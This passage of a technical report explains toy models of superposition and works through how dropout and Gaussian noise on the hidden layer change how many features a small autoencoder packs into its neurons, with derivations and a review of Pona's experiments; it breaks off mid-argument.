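# Dropout and noise injection in toy models of superposition

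## What are toy models of superposition, and what does it mean to add noise to them?

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network that researchers train on made-up data to study how a network can store more features than it has neurons. The network is an autoencoder, which squeezes its input through a narrow hidden layer and then tries to rebuild it. Each number in the input stands for one feature, a property that a real network might represent, such as whether a picture contains a dog's snout. When the features outnumber the hidden neurons, the model must either drop some features or let them share neurons. In superposition, features share neurons, and the model stores more features than it has hidden dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles.

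Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the standard version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They wanted to explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which is an obstacle to interpretability, the effort to work out what happens inside trained networks. The features in a toy model are known in advance, so researchers can inspect the trained weights to see how the model represents each one.

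In that model, the decoder receives exactly the values the encoder produced. Training in practice often disturbs such values. Dropout, a common technique against overfitting, switches off random neurons at every training step, and other methods add random numbers to the neurons' values. Both are easy to try on a toy model, but it is much harder to predict whether the disturbed layer will hold fewer features, or the same ones in a new arrangement, perhaps with spare copies.

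### The ReLU-output model

The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The hidden layer h has m neurons, with m smaller than n. The model is

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction in the hidden space that carries feature i. The decoder uses the same matrix, transposed, so output i measures how far h points along W_i. Elhage and colleagues tied the weights in this way partly to leave no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. The bias b lets the model answer with a feature's average value when it doesn't store the feature, and a negative bias can also cut off small false signals.

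Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

It helps to write out a single output. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split it into signal and interference:

x'_i = ReLU( ||W_i||² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

The first term is the feature itself, at full strength when W_i has length 1. The sum is interference, the false signal that other features add to output i when their directions are not at right angles to W_i.

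### Why the ReLU makes packing possible

Without the final ReLU, superposition never helps. Elhage and colleagues adapt an older result on linear networks to show that the loss then has two competing parts, a benefit for each feature stored and a penalty for every squared overlap (W_i · W_j)². A linear model does best by keeping the m most important features and discarding the others.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of the ReLU in the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise (p is 1 − S in the notation above), and W = [1, −1], so the hidden value is h = x_1 − x_2. The two features have opposite directions and are called an antipodal pair. If only the first feature is on, h = 1. Output 1 is then correct, and output 2 would be −1, but the ReLU turns it into the correct 0. The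 model fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and both outputs are 0. This happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 2, so the expected loss is 2p². If the model instead uses the dimension for the first feature alone and always outputs 0 for the second, the expected loss is p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower loss whenever p is below 1/2. Without the ReLU, the antipodal pair has an expected loss of 2p, twice that of dropping a feature, however sparse the inputs are.

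The exact crossover depends on the inputs and biases. With the toy model's own inputs (values spread between 0 and 1), the antipodal pair has a loss of p²/3, while dropping a feature and outputting its average has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing gives the lower loss when p is below 4/7, even without tuning the pair's biases.

For larger models, Elhage and colleagues group the terms of the loss by the number of active features. As S approaches 1, inputs with a single active feature dominate the loss. On these inputs, negative interference adds no loss because the ReLU sets it to zero, but positive interference still adds some.

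### Five features in two dimensions

Later work on dropout keeps returning to an example from Elhage and colleagues, a model with five features of unequal importance and two hidden neurons. On dense inputs, where every feature is always on, the model stores the two most important features at right angles and does not store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two antipodal pairs and drops the fifth. At 90% it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. The forum post *Superposition and Dropout* reproduces the dense and 90% results, on which its comparisons depend, before adding dropout.

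Interference is easy to calculate for the pentagon, whose corners are 72° apart. With unit-length directions, two neighbours overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and two corners that are not neighbours overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If the bias is zero and only one feature is on, at full strength, its own output is 1. The ReLU changes the outputs for the two far corners from −0.81 to 0. The outputs for the two neighbours are each 0.31 when they should be 0, for a total squared error of about 0.19. Without the ReLU, the error would be 1.5.

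When two neighbouring features are on, each has an output of 1.31 instead of 1. The other three outputs are negative before the ReLU, so the error is again 0.19. When the two features are not neighbours, each has an output of only 0.19, the inactive feature between them has an output of 0.62, and the error rises to about 1.69. The pentagon therefore keeps the average error low only if such pairs are rare. Two or more of the five features are on in 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, and in 8% at 90% sparsity.

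A negative bias can remove the interference from neighbouring features. A bias of −0.31 would bring their outputs to 0, but would also reduce the active feature's output to 0.69. The model can make up for that with longer weight vectors. With a squared length of about 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a full-strength feature comes out as 1 and its neighbours as 0. But weaker features then come out too low, with a half-strength feature returned as 0.28 instead of 0.5. Elhage and colleagues find that trained pentagons end up with a slight negative bias and somewhat adjusted weights.

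They also warn that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the weights, often gets stuck in a suboptimal arrangement when the hidden layer has two dimensions. They had to fit each model several times and keep the best result. Any single picture of a two-neuron model, with or without noise, is therefore somewhat suspect.

### Geometry, and how to count features

With many identical features the shapes become more regular. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden neurons and tracked a quantity they call dimensions per feature:

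m / ||W||_F², where ||W||_F² = Σ_i ||W_i||²

A stored feature has a squared length near 1 and a dropped one has a squared length near 0, so the sum roughly counts the stored features. As sparsity rises, this ratio falls unevenly. It stays at two "sticky" values, first at 1, where every stored feature has its own dimension, and then over a wide range of sparsity at 1/2, where the features sit in antipodal pairs.

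A finer measure gives each feature its own fraction of a dimension:

D_i = ||W_i||² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. For a pentagon corner the denominator is 1 plus the 1.5 of interference computed above, so D_i = 2/5, which matches five features sharing two dimensions. In the trained models these fractions cluster at 3/4 (tetrahedron), 2/3 (triangle), 1/2 (antipodal pair), 2/5 (pentagon) and 3/8 (square antiprism, a twisted cube with eight corners). These shapes tend to occupy subspaces at right angles to each other, so a feature interferes only with the others in its own shape. Several of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how charges on a sphere spread out when they repel each other, because with fixed lengths and zero bias the single-feature loss is a packing problem of the same kind. Elhage and colleagues suspected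 that the geometry was "too elegant to be true" of networks in general.

Three measures recur in the experiments with noise. The feature norm, ||W_i||, shows whether the model stores feature i. The matrix W^T W has the squared norms on its diagonal and the overlaps between pairs of features off it, so it shows how all the features are packed together. Dimensions per feature reduces that matrix to a single number and is the least reliable of the three. Ten features with a squared norm of 1/2 in five neurons give a value of 1, the same as five fully stored features with a neuron each. *Superposition and Dropout* attributes one odd result to this weakness.

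In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) use a better count, (Σ_i ||W_i||²)² / Σ_i ||W_i||⁴, which gives 10 in the first case and 5 in the second. D_i also stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same factor. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call the same fraction capacity and prove that the capacities of all features sum to at most the number of hidden dimensions.

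This report always uses n for the number of features and m for the number of hidden neurons, as Elhage and colleagues do, but some papers swap them. Shi and colleagues use d for the number of features, but other papers use it for the number of neurons.

### What theory says about the noiseless model

For several years, the evidence about these models was mostly pictures of trained weights. Many mathematical results appeared in 2026, though each changes or simplifies some part of the setup.

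*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on how much an autoencoder can reduce the loss. Its autoencoders have m neurons and use an odd power, x^k, as the output function instead of a ReLU. If each feature is on with probability p, the best possible reduction without superposition is of order p·m. With superposition and more than m^k features, the reduction reaches order p·m^k once p is below about m^(−k). For a cubic output and ten neurons, superposition therefore improves the reduction a hundredfold, ignoring constants, when each feature is on less than once in a thousand inputs. The bounds match in this very sparse range but diverge at larger p. The theorem also assumes equally important features, no bias and values symmetric around zero, so it covers a close relative of the ReLU-output model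 rather than the model itself. It doesn't show that training finds the best weights. The proof constructs them with finite-field algebra, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent finds anything so structured.

Guo and colleagues keep the ReLU and the bias, so they rely on approximations rather than proofs. They trained models of varying width m on n = 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active at a time. In narrow models the features split into two groups, one stored and one with lengths near zero, even though nothing in the data distinguishes them. Past a critical width the model stores every feature. That width grows like E·log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features, which gives about 265 neurons here, up to a constant factor. Beyond it, the loss falls roughly as 1/m. The narrow models also use superposition, since they always store more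 features than they have neurons. So if a model trained with noise leaves some features out, the noise may only have moved it towards a state that narrow models reach without noise.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study only whether ReLU(W^T W x + b) identifies the correct set of active features when each feature is either on or off. It does so with high probability if the feature directions are suitably spread, the active features are chosen at random, and their expected number is at most order m/log n. If an adversary can choose the active features, the guarantee holds only for up to order √m of them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a conditional proof that features divide into separate subspaces and spread evenly within each, which would explain the fractional dimensions.

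All of this depends on the features being independent. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on which words occur together in Wikipedia text and found that interference can help when features are correlated, because "December" is evidence for "Christmas". Related words ended up close together instead of far apart. The experiments with noise mostly use independent features, where interference only makes reconstruction worse.

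### No preferred axes, and why polysemanticity is a different thing

Nothing in the noiseless model ties a feature to a particular neuron. Take any rotation O of the hidden space and replace W by OW. The output depends on the weights only through W^T W (and b), and

(OW)^T (OW) = W^T O^T O W = W^T W

so the rotated model computes the same function with the same loss. A pentagon can sit at any angle. The forum post *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model* checks this by training many two-neuron models without dropout and plotting the direction of the longest feature vector in each. The directions spread evenly around the circle. In the field's vocabulary, the hidden layer has no privileged basis: the neuron axes are no more special than any others.

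Neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features, without any superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features start out aligned with the two neuron axes and are then rotated by 45°. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the features are still at right angles, so they don't interfere with each other, and rotating them back makes each neuron respond to only one feature again. Prieto and colleagues accordingly define superposition without mentioning neurons. Under their definition, a set of features is in superposition if every feature overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can still recover them all to a chosen accuracy.

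If a model stores more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must be polysemantic, because each stored feature uses at least one neuron. Polysemantic neurons can also occur in models with enough neurons for every feature. Shi and colleagues review such models, in which the random starting weights put several features on one neuron and regularisation or noise then keeps them there.

This distinction matters for dropout. A training method could make every neuron easier to read by rotating the features towards the axes, without changing W^T W and therefore the amount of superposition. It could also reduce superposition while leaving the neurons as mixed as before. A claim that noise "reduces superposition" therefore needs evidence from W^T W, since inspecting single neurons isn't enough.

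### Adding dropout or noise

Both kinds of disturbance enter at the same place, between the encoder and the decoder:

h = Wx

h' = disturbed h

x' = ReLU(W^T h' + b)

The perturbation applies only to the hidden layer, not to the input or the target. The model has to reconstruct the original x from the perturbed hidden layer h', with a new perturbation at every training step. At test time there is no perturbation, so h' = h.

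Dropout sets each hidden neuron to zero independently with probability r, the dropout rate. In a two-neuron model at r = 0.5, both neurons survive on a quarter of the steps, one survives on half, and neither survives on the remaining quarter, when the output is ReLU(b). This disturbs the model much more severely than the same rate would disturb a layer of thousands of neurons.

Plain dropout also weakens the signal, since the average of h' is (1 − r)h. Rescaling corrects for this by multiplying the surviving neurons by 1/(1 − r) during training. The average is then h, and neuron i has variance h_i² r/(1 − r). Without rescaling, the hidden signal at test time is 1/(1 − r) times its training average, or twice as large at r = 0.5, unless the weights are reduced to match.

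In this model, dropout can reach the same training loss with the same arrangement of features whether or not the surviving values are rescaled. Because the weights are tied, dividing W by √(1 − r) multiplies every signal by 1/(1 − r), as rescaling does. But the weight lengths differ between the two versions, and dimensions per feature depends on those lengths. At r = 0.5, the same arrangement has half as many dimensions per feature without rescaling as with it, so results from the two versions can't be plotted on the same axis.

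Additive activation noise sets h' = h + ξ, where ξ is usually a list of independent Gaussian (bell-curve) random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². The size of this noise doesn't depend on the input, whereas dropout most affects the neurons with the largest activations and doesn't change a neuron that is already at zero. Shi and colleagues include the noise term in their model and trace its effect on the output, but only for decoders without a ReLU.

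Gaussian noise and dropout also differ in whether they depend on the neuron axes. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction has the same distribution after any rotation, so rotating the model doesn't change its expected loss, and the hidden layer still has no privileged basis. Dropout removes whole neurons, so it acts only along the neuron axes, and the argument that a pentagon can sit at any angle no longer holds.

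## How does noise on the hidden layer change what the network is trained to do?

A network trained with noise on its hidden layer minimises the average loss over that noise. For a linear decoder, this average is exactly the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the weights. The penalty shows which arrangements of features have a higher loss because of the noise. The toy model's output ReLU complicates the formula, so it is easier to leave the ReLU out at first and add it back at the end, when several of the results still hold.

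### The average loss for a linear decoder

Write the disturbed layer as h' = h + e, where e averages to zero on every input. Gaussian noise and rescaled dropout both fit this form. With no ReLU, the disturbance simply adds Σ_k W_ki e_k to output i. The squared error then contains the error of the undisturbed model, the square of the added term, and a product of the two, which averages to zero. If the disturbances of different neurons are independent, this leaves

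average loss = undisturbed loss + Σ_k Var(e_k) T_k

where T_k = Σ_i W_ki²

T_k is the squared length of row k of W, which is the sum of the squared weights connecting neuron k to all the features. (This assumes all features are equally important. Otherwise each W_ki² is multiplied by I_i.) *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014) derives the same penalty for autoencoders in general. The penalty is exact for noise of any size, as long as the decoder is linear and the loss is squared error.

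For Gaussian noise, Var(e_k) is σ² for every neuron, and the penalty is

σ² Σ_k T_k = σ² ||W||_F²

This has the form of weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Poole and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and used the learned weights as the starting point for a classifier. With noise on the input alone, the classifier made 145 test errors. Adding dropout to the hidden layer reduced that to 138, but adding Gaussian noise there raised it to 159. They used the equivalence to explain this disappointing result, remarking that such noise "simply does weight decay".

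The equivalence is this strong only because the toy model uses the same matrix to encode and decode. Shi and colleagues give the linear formula for a decoder with its own weights, where the noise term depends only on the decoder's weights. Such a model could make its encoder ten times stronger and its decoder ten times weaker, which would reduce the penalty by a factor of a hundred without changing the outputs. Tied weights prevent this because a longer W_i lifts feature i further above the noise but also makes the feature's own output too large.

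For rescaled dropout, Var(e_k) is h_k² r/(1 − r). Writing λ for r/(1 − r), the penalty on a given input is

λ Σ_k h_k² T_k

The factor λ is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1, 0.67 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.5. Poole and colleagues use r(1 − r) instead of λ because they don't rescale the surviving neurons. Leaving out the rescaling also changes the first part of the loss.

Unlike the Gaussian penalty, this one depends on the input. It also treats the neurons individually, since each neuron's squared activation multiplies its own T_k. Khalfaoui, Boyd and Vert (2019, *Adaptive structured noise injection for shallow and deep neural networks*) attribute this to the noise being independent across neurons. They show that if a single random factor multiplied the whole layer, the penalty in a linear model would stay the same under any rotation.

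### A feature's own error and its error in other outputs

Suppose that feature i is the only one on, at full strength. Then h_k = W_ki, and the dropout penalty splits by output:

error in feature i's own output: λ Σ_k W_ki⁴

error in the output of another feature j: λ Σ_k W_ki² W_kj²

A feature's own error falls as the feature spreads across more neurons. A feature of length 1 that lies entirely on one neuron has Σ_k W_ki⁴ = 1. If it spreads evenly across q neurons, each squared weight is 1/q and the sum is q · (1/q)² = 1/q.

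The cross error is zero only when the two features share no neurons, so making them orthogonal isn't enough. For example, W_1 = (1, 1)/√2 and W_2 = (1, −1)/√2 are orthogonal but share both neurons. Without dropout, feature 1 contributes +1/2 to output 2 through the first neuron and −1/2 through the second, and these cancel. When dropout removes only one of the neurons, the other's contribution remains, and feature 1 interferes with output 2.

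Spreading a feature over more neurons lowers its own error but raises the cross error, because the feature then shares neurons with more of the other features. In the linear model with two features and two neurons, these effects cancel exactly. If each feature has a neuron to itself, an active feature has an own error of λ and a cross error of 0. If both features lie on the diagonals, as in the example, both errors are λ/2.

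The tie follows from a formula in Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*. They study linear networks with one hidden layer, including autoencoders with tied weights, whose inputs are uncorrelated and have unit size. On average over those inputs, h_k² equals T_k, so the penalty becomes

λ Σ_k T_k²

Multiplying out the square of T_k gives the sum of all the features' own errors and cross errors. The toy model's inputs aren't centred on zero, but when inputs with one active feature dominate, the same expression holds, multiplied by p/3, where p is the probability that a feature is active.

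For a fixed total weight, this sum is smallest when every neuron has the same T_k. Mianjy and colleagues call such a network equalised. They prove that a rotation can always equalise a tied linear autoencoder while leaving its loss without dropout unchanged. They also prove that at any nonzero dropout rate, every local minimum is equalised. In their simulations with 20 and 80 hidden neurons, training quickly evened out T_k across the neurons, and did so faster at higher dropout rates.

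Requiring the neurons to carry equal shares is much weaker than requiring features to align with the neurons. A feature that is alone in a two-neuron layer should lie on a diagonal, where each neuron carries half of it. A regular pentagon of features meets the requirement at every orientation, because T_k is always 5/2 for both neurons. So although dropout acts along the neuron axes, its penalty in the linear model doesn't favor any orientation of the pentagon.

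Under the formula, the error does grow as more features are packed into the same neurons. If N features of length 1 share m neurons evenly, then T_k = N/m, and an active feature causes an error of λN/m across all the outputs. This is λ for two features at right angles in two neurons, and 2.5λ for the pentagon, which has five features in two neurons. If the active feature were alone, only its own share of that error would remain.

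### Does spreading a feature expose it to more damage?

A comment under *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model* suggests why dropout might inhibit superposition. If dropout removes each neuron with probability r, a feature spread across q neurons stays intact only if all q survive, which has probability (1 − r)^q. Dropout is therefore more likely to damage features that use more neurons.

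Spreading a feature over more neurons makes dropout more likely to affect it. At r = 0.4, a feature on one neuron escapes 60% of the time, and a feature on five neurons escapes 7.8% of the time. But training minimises squared error, which depends on how much of the signal is lost. For a feature at full strength, with W_i of length 1 spread evenly over its neurons, no rescaling and no bias, the output equals the fraction of those neurons that survive. A feature on one neuron therefore has an output of 1 or 0, for a squared error of 0 or 1. With five neurons, the most common outcome is that three survive, which gives an output of 0.6 and a squared error of 0.16.

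| At r = 0.4 | One neuron | Five neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that every neuron survives | 60% | 7.8% |
| Chance that no neuron survives | 40% | 1.0% |
| Average squared error at length 1 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Average squared error at the best length | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The last row lets the model adjust the length of W_i, and its values are the same with or without rescaling. Spreading the feature over five neurons cuts its average error by more than two thirds, even though dropout affects it on more than 90% of steps. For a single feature, the effect is therefore the opposite of what the argument implies.

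The (1 − r)^q argument's conclusion about superposition may still be correct, but the reason must be the cross error, which the argument leaves out because it treats each feature separately. A feature that uses five neurons leaves fewer neurons free of its signal, and each of the five can pass an uncancelled piece of that signal to other features.

### Shrinkage

Dropout also changes how long the feature vectors should be. Take a feature that has a neuron to itself, with zero bias, and let a be its squared length ||W_i||². With rescaling, the output is ax/(1 − r) when the neuron survives and 0 when it doesn't. Averaged over dropout, the squared error is

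x² [ (1 − r)(1 − a/(1 − r))² + r ]

The second term is the unavoidable error from the steps on which the neuron is dropped. The first term is zero at a = 1 − r, so that is the best squared length. Without rescaling, the output is ax when the neuron is kept, so the best value is a = 1, and the remaining error is again rx².

The outputs of the two versions differ only at test time. At r = 0.4, the rescaled model has learned a squared length of 0.6, so it returns only 60% of the feature's value, while the other model returns all of it. When researchers count dimensions per feature, part of the apparently weaker storage therefore comes from the rescaling convention.

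A feature spread evenly over q otherwise unused neurons shrinks less. With rescaling, the same calculation gives a = q/(q + λ), which is 0.88 for five neurons at r = 0.4.

A trained bias makes the shrinkage stronger. Dropout can't touch the bias, so the model does better by letting the bias supply some of the feature's average value and relying less on the neuron. With the toy model's inputs, the best squared length for a feature on one neuron becomes

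a = c/(c + λ), with c = 1 − 3p/4

At r = 0.4, this is 0.58 for a feature that is on in a tenth of inputs, close to the 0.6 given by the simple rule, but only 0.27 for a feature that is always on. So dense features can look barely stored under dropout even when each has its own neuron.

The behavior of a full layer follows from Mianjy and colleagues' solution for the linear autoencoder. If all features have equal strength, the layer keeps m independent directions and shrinks the squared length of each to 1 − r. Spreading no longer helps, because it raises the features' cross errors by exactly as much as it lowers their own errors.

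If the features differ in strength, dropout can remove some altogether. The optimal linear network subtracts the same amount from the strength of every direction it keeps, and it discards directions weaker than that amount. If a network with two neurons must reproduce one feature at strength 1 and another at strength s, it keeps the second only if s is above r/(2 − r), which is 0.25 at r = 0.4. Below that, it stores one feature in a layer with room for two. At the optimum the neurons carry equal shares, so both features lie across both neurons, and any weight given to the weak one adds to the damage done to the strong one. This happens without superposition, which a linear network never uses, so an experiment in which dropout leaves weak features unstored is not, on its own, evidence about superposition.

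Gaussian noise also shrinks features, but by an amount that depends on how rare they are. For one feature on one neuron, still with a linear decoder, let v be the variance of the feature's value. With the best bias, the average loss is

(1 − a)² v + σ² a

which is smallest at a = 1 − σ²/(2v), or at zero if that is negative. The toy model's features have v = p/3 − p²/4. A feature that is on in a tenth of inputs is no longer worth storing once σ exceeds 0.25. For one that is on in a hundredth of inputs, σ = 0.08 is enough. The noise is there on every input, and the benefit of storing the feature comes only when the feature is on. Dropout has no such cut-off for a lone feature, since its damage and the feature's benefit become rare together.

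### Restoring the output ReLU

The ReLU has little effect on a feature's own output. If only that feature is on and the bias is not negative, every surviving neuron contributes a positive amount, so the ReLU leaves the output unchanged. The figures for own error and shrinkage on one neuron therefore also hold in the toy model.

In the other outputs, the ReLU removes every disturbance that comes out negative. For example, suppose four features of length 1 form two antipodal pairs, one along each neuron axis, with zero bias. In the linear model, dropout would add an error of 2λ for each active feature, half of it in the output of the feature's opposite. When only one feature is active, that output is always negative or zero before the ReLU, so the ReLU removes that half of the error. The remaining error is λ, the same as for two features with a neuron each, so antipodal packing adds no dropout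 error on these inputs.

Turning the four features onto the diagonals gives the same total error. Each feature's own error falls to λ/2, and its leaks into the two perpendicular features add λ/4 each, because the ReLU halves each leak. If the layer holds only two perpendicular features, there is one leak instead of two, so the total is 3λ/4, which is lower than on the axes.

So the ReLU can break the linear model's ties, and the direction depends on how many features the layer holds. In the models trained for *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model*, features avoid the neuron axes at low dropout rates and align with them above about 50%. These one-feature calculations show no such reversal as r grows, so the explanation presumably involves the biases and the inputs with several active features.

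*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows what to expect from small Gaussian noise, though it studied noise on a network's inputs. Bishop expanded the network's output in powers of the noise and averaged the squared error. The leading correction contains the squared first derivatives of the output and a second-derivative term that can be arbitrarily negative. Bishop showed that, to leading order, the second-derivative term vanishes at the function that minimises the loss. Training with noise then amounts to penalising the squared slope of the network's function, which is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, the standard way of favouring smooth solutions. This result assumes that the noise is small and that the network is flexible enough to reach the best function. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) studies Gaussian noise added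 to the hidden layers of a nonlinear network.

The toy model's decoder is a network whose input is h, so the slope penalty applies to it as well. The slope of output i with respect to neuron k is W_ki if the output is positive and zero if the ReLU has set it to zero. Small Gaussian noise therefore adds a penalty of σ² ||W_i||² for each positive output and none for an output whose value before the ReLU is safely below zero. Weight decay would penalize the weights of both. The toy model isn't flexible enough for Bishop's full theorem to apply, but this doesn't matter away from the ReLU's kink, where the second derivatives are zero.

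With zero bias and an empty input, the input to an inactive feature's ReLU sits at the kink. Noise then makes the output positive half the time, and the average squared error is half its linear value. A negative bias reduces this error quickly. Let τ = σ||W_i|| be the typical size of the noise in output i. A bias of −τ cuts the error to 7.5% of its linear value, and a bias of −2τ cuts it to 0.6%. The model also uses a negative bias against interference, with the same drawback for active features. Even so, the cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.08 above are too pessimistic for the ReLU model, because rare features can survive more Gaussian noise than weight decay would allow.

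In wide layers, noise and interference become hard to tell apart. Guo and colleagues split the ReLU model's loss into errors on active and inactive features. For both, they model the interference as a Gaussian random variable and estimate its variance from the number of active features and the layer's width. For 10,000 features of length 1 in 1,000 neurons, with 50 active at a time, their formula gives a variance of 0.06. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in the hidden layer would add σ² to this variance, which is only 0.01 for σ = 0.1.

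Fifty active features in general directions spread their signal almost evenly over the neurons, so dropout adds a disturbance to each output with a variance of about 0.067λ. At r = 0.5 the total variance is 0.127, the same as the formula gives for 500 neurons without dropout. In this regime, dropout at any rate r raises the interference to the level of a layer with (1 − r)m neurons, so the width a model needs to store every feature should rise by a factor of about 1/(1 − r). This estimate is for wide layers with well-spread features. It doesn't apply to models with two or five neurons, where a feature can have a large share of its weight on one neuron.

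Dropout behaves differently from weight decay once nonlinearities are present. Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, analysed ReLU networks with squared error and found clear differences between the two. On some simple data sets, dropout produced negative weights even though the correct output was the sum of the inputs. The theory is more complete for linear networks. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the exact penalty to linear networks of any depth, but lists nonlinear activations as an open question.

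The average loss also leaves out part of dropout's effect. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) divides dropout's effect on each training step into a systematic part, which comes from the change in the average loss, and a random part that averages to zero. All the penalties above belong to the systematic part. The random part could still affect which arrangement training reaches, especially when several have nearly the same loss, as the ties above suggest. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) proposes a deterministic version of dropout for transformers that replaces the random masks with a computed penalty.

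The two parts would be easy to separate in a toy model. A layer of two neurons has only four possible dropout masks and a layer of five has 32, so one can compute the exact average loss over all masks at every step, even with a ReLU, and train on that instead of sampling masks. If the features then settled into the same arrangement as under ordinary dropout, the average loss would be enough to explain the arrangement.

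## Does dropout reduce the number of features a toy model packs in?

In most settings, dropout reduces the number of features a toy model packs in. The main evidence is *Superposition and Dropout*, which Edoardo Pona posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2023 as part of a hackathon project. Pona added dropout to the hidden layer of Elhage and colleagues' ReLU-output model and trained it at a range of sparsities with dropout rates of 0.4 and 0.15. The models had either 5 features and 2 neurons or 20 features and 5 neurons. In some runs all features were equally important, and in others importance fell exponentially from each feature to the next.

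### Fewer features on sparse inputs

The two-neuron model is the easiest to interpret because its feature directions can be plotted in two dimensions. With dropout, it still stores more features as the inputs become sparser, but it stores at most four, arranged as two antipodal pairs. It never stores the fifth feature needed to form a pentagon at any sparsity Pona tried.

In a comment under the post, Pona attributes this to dropout varying each feature's direction, which means the features can't sit as close together. With two neurons the variation is drastic, because removing one collapses the pentagon onto a line, where features on the same side of zero can't be told apart. Two antipodal pairs aligned with the neurons are less easily confused, since dropping a neuron removes one pair and leaves the other unchanged.

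The size of this effect is easy to calculate when only one feature is active. The table gives the average squared error across all outputs, summed over the five features, each switched on alone at full strength. The features are equally important, the biases are zero, and each arrangement has its best length.

| Dropout rate | Pentagon (five features stored) | Two antipodal pairs (four stored) |
|---|---|---|
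| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 1.46 | 1.60 |
| 0.4 | 2.53 | 2.60 |

The pentagon has the lower error in every row, so these inputs alone don't explain the missing fifth feature. But its advantage falls from 0.20 to 0.07. With a margin that small, representing four features can be better than representing five if the fifth is slightly less important, and the features in Pona's two-neuron plots do differ in importance.

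Dropout also changes the simplest packing decision, whether to put a second feature on a neuron that already has one. The alternative is to leave that feature out and let its bias answer with its average value. Let p be the probability that a feature is on. If stored features have zero bias, storing the second one as the antipodal partner of the first reduces the loss by (1 − r)(p − p²)/3, and using the bias reduces it by p²/4. Dropout cuts the first figure and has no effect on the second, because it never touches the bias. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only when p is below

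4(1 − r) / (4(1 − r) + 3)

This is 57% without dropout, 53% at a rate of 0.15 and 44% at 0.4. So in this small case superposition can still help under dropout, but the features have to be sparser.

The larger models show the same pattern with more features. For each model, Pona plotted the length of every feature vector as a bar, coloured by how much the feature overlaps with others, next to the matrix W^T W. At high sparsity, the models trained with dropout have less superposition than those trained without it. When all features are equally important, Pona reports no other effect on packing.

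With dropout, the change from storing a few features to packing in many also becomes gradual. Elhage and colleagues found sharp transitions in the noiseless model. For two features in one dimension, they showed analytically that the loss curves of two arrangements cross, so the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other. Pona found that the change hardly looks like a phase transition with dropout, and left the reason as an open question.

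### A worse model, or a differently packed one?

Dropout also made the models worse at reconstruction, so they may have been too poorly trained to have learned to pack in their features. If so, dropout would reduce superposition only in the sense that stopping training early does.

Pona found that dropout was not just slowing training down, because dropout models trained with more compute still performed worse than the model without dropout. Pona also trained a model without dropout only until it performed as well as the dropout model, and it still had much more superposition.

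The equal-performance comparison is the most useful control in the study because it rules out that any model with this much error would have the same sparse packing. It would be stronger if the post's text gave loss values, mentioned repeated runs, and specified whether dropout was on when Pona measured performance. Whether dropout was on affects how early the clean model's training had to stop. At r = 0.4, a feature on a single neuron loses 40% of its squared signal with dropout on, however long training lasts. With dropout off, it loses 16% if the surviving activations were rescaled during training and nothing if they weren't.

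The mathematics therefore predicts a lasting performance gap, at least with dropout on. Pona also found that at the lower rate of 0.15, both performance and superposition were between those of the clean model and the model at 0.4, which fits this prediction.

A comparison with a clean three-neuron model trained to convergence is still missing. Dropout at 0.4 leaves an average of three out of five neurons active, and Guo and colleagues found that clean models with too few neurons also leave features out. The comparison would show whether dropout affects the feature count beyond making the layer narrower. The early-stopped model can't show this because it still has all five neurons active on every step.

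### Weak features on dense inputs

Dropout seems to add superposition in one setting, when the inputs are dense and the features differ in importance. In that setting, a model trained without dropout stores only the few most important features. Pona's dropout models also gave small weights to the less important ones. This didn't happen when the features were equally important.

Pona offers an explanation but labels it mostly speculative. Dropout can damage even the most important features, so the model shifts part of their representation to the biases, which dropout doesn't affect, and the weights shrink. Interference between two features depends on the product of their weights, so it shrinks too, and the model is penalized less for representing minor features.

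The first step is right. With a trained bias, the best squared length of an always-on feature on its own neuron is only 0.27 at r = 0.4, assuming rescaling. The second step has a problem, which shows up in a linear model with one neuron and two features. (A linear model is a fair test here, because Pona saw the weak features in dense linear models as well, so the output ReLU can't be essential.)

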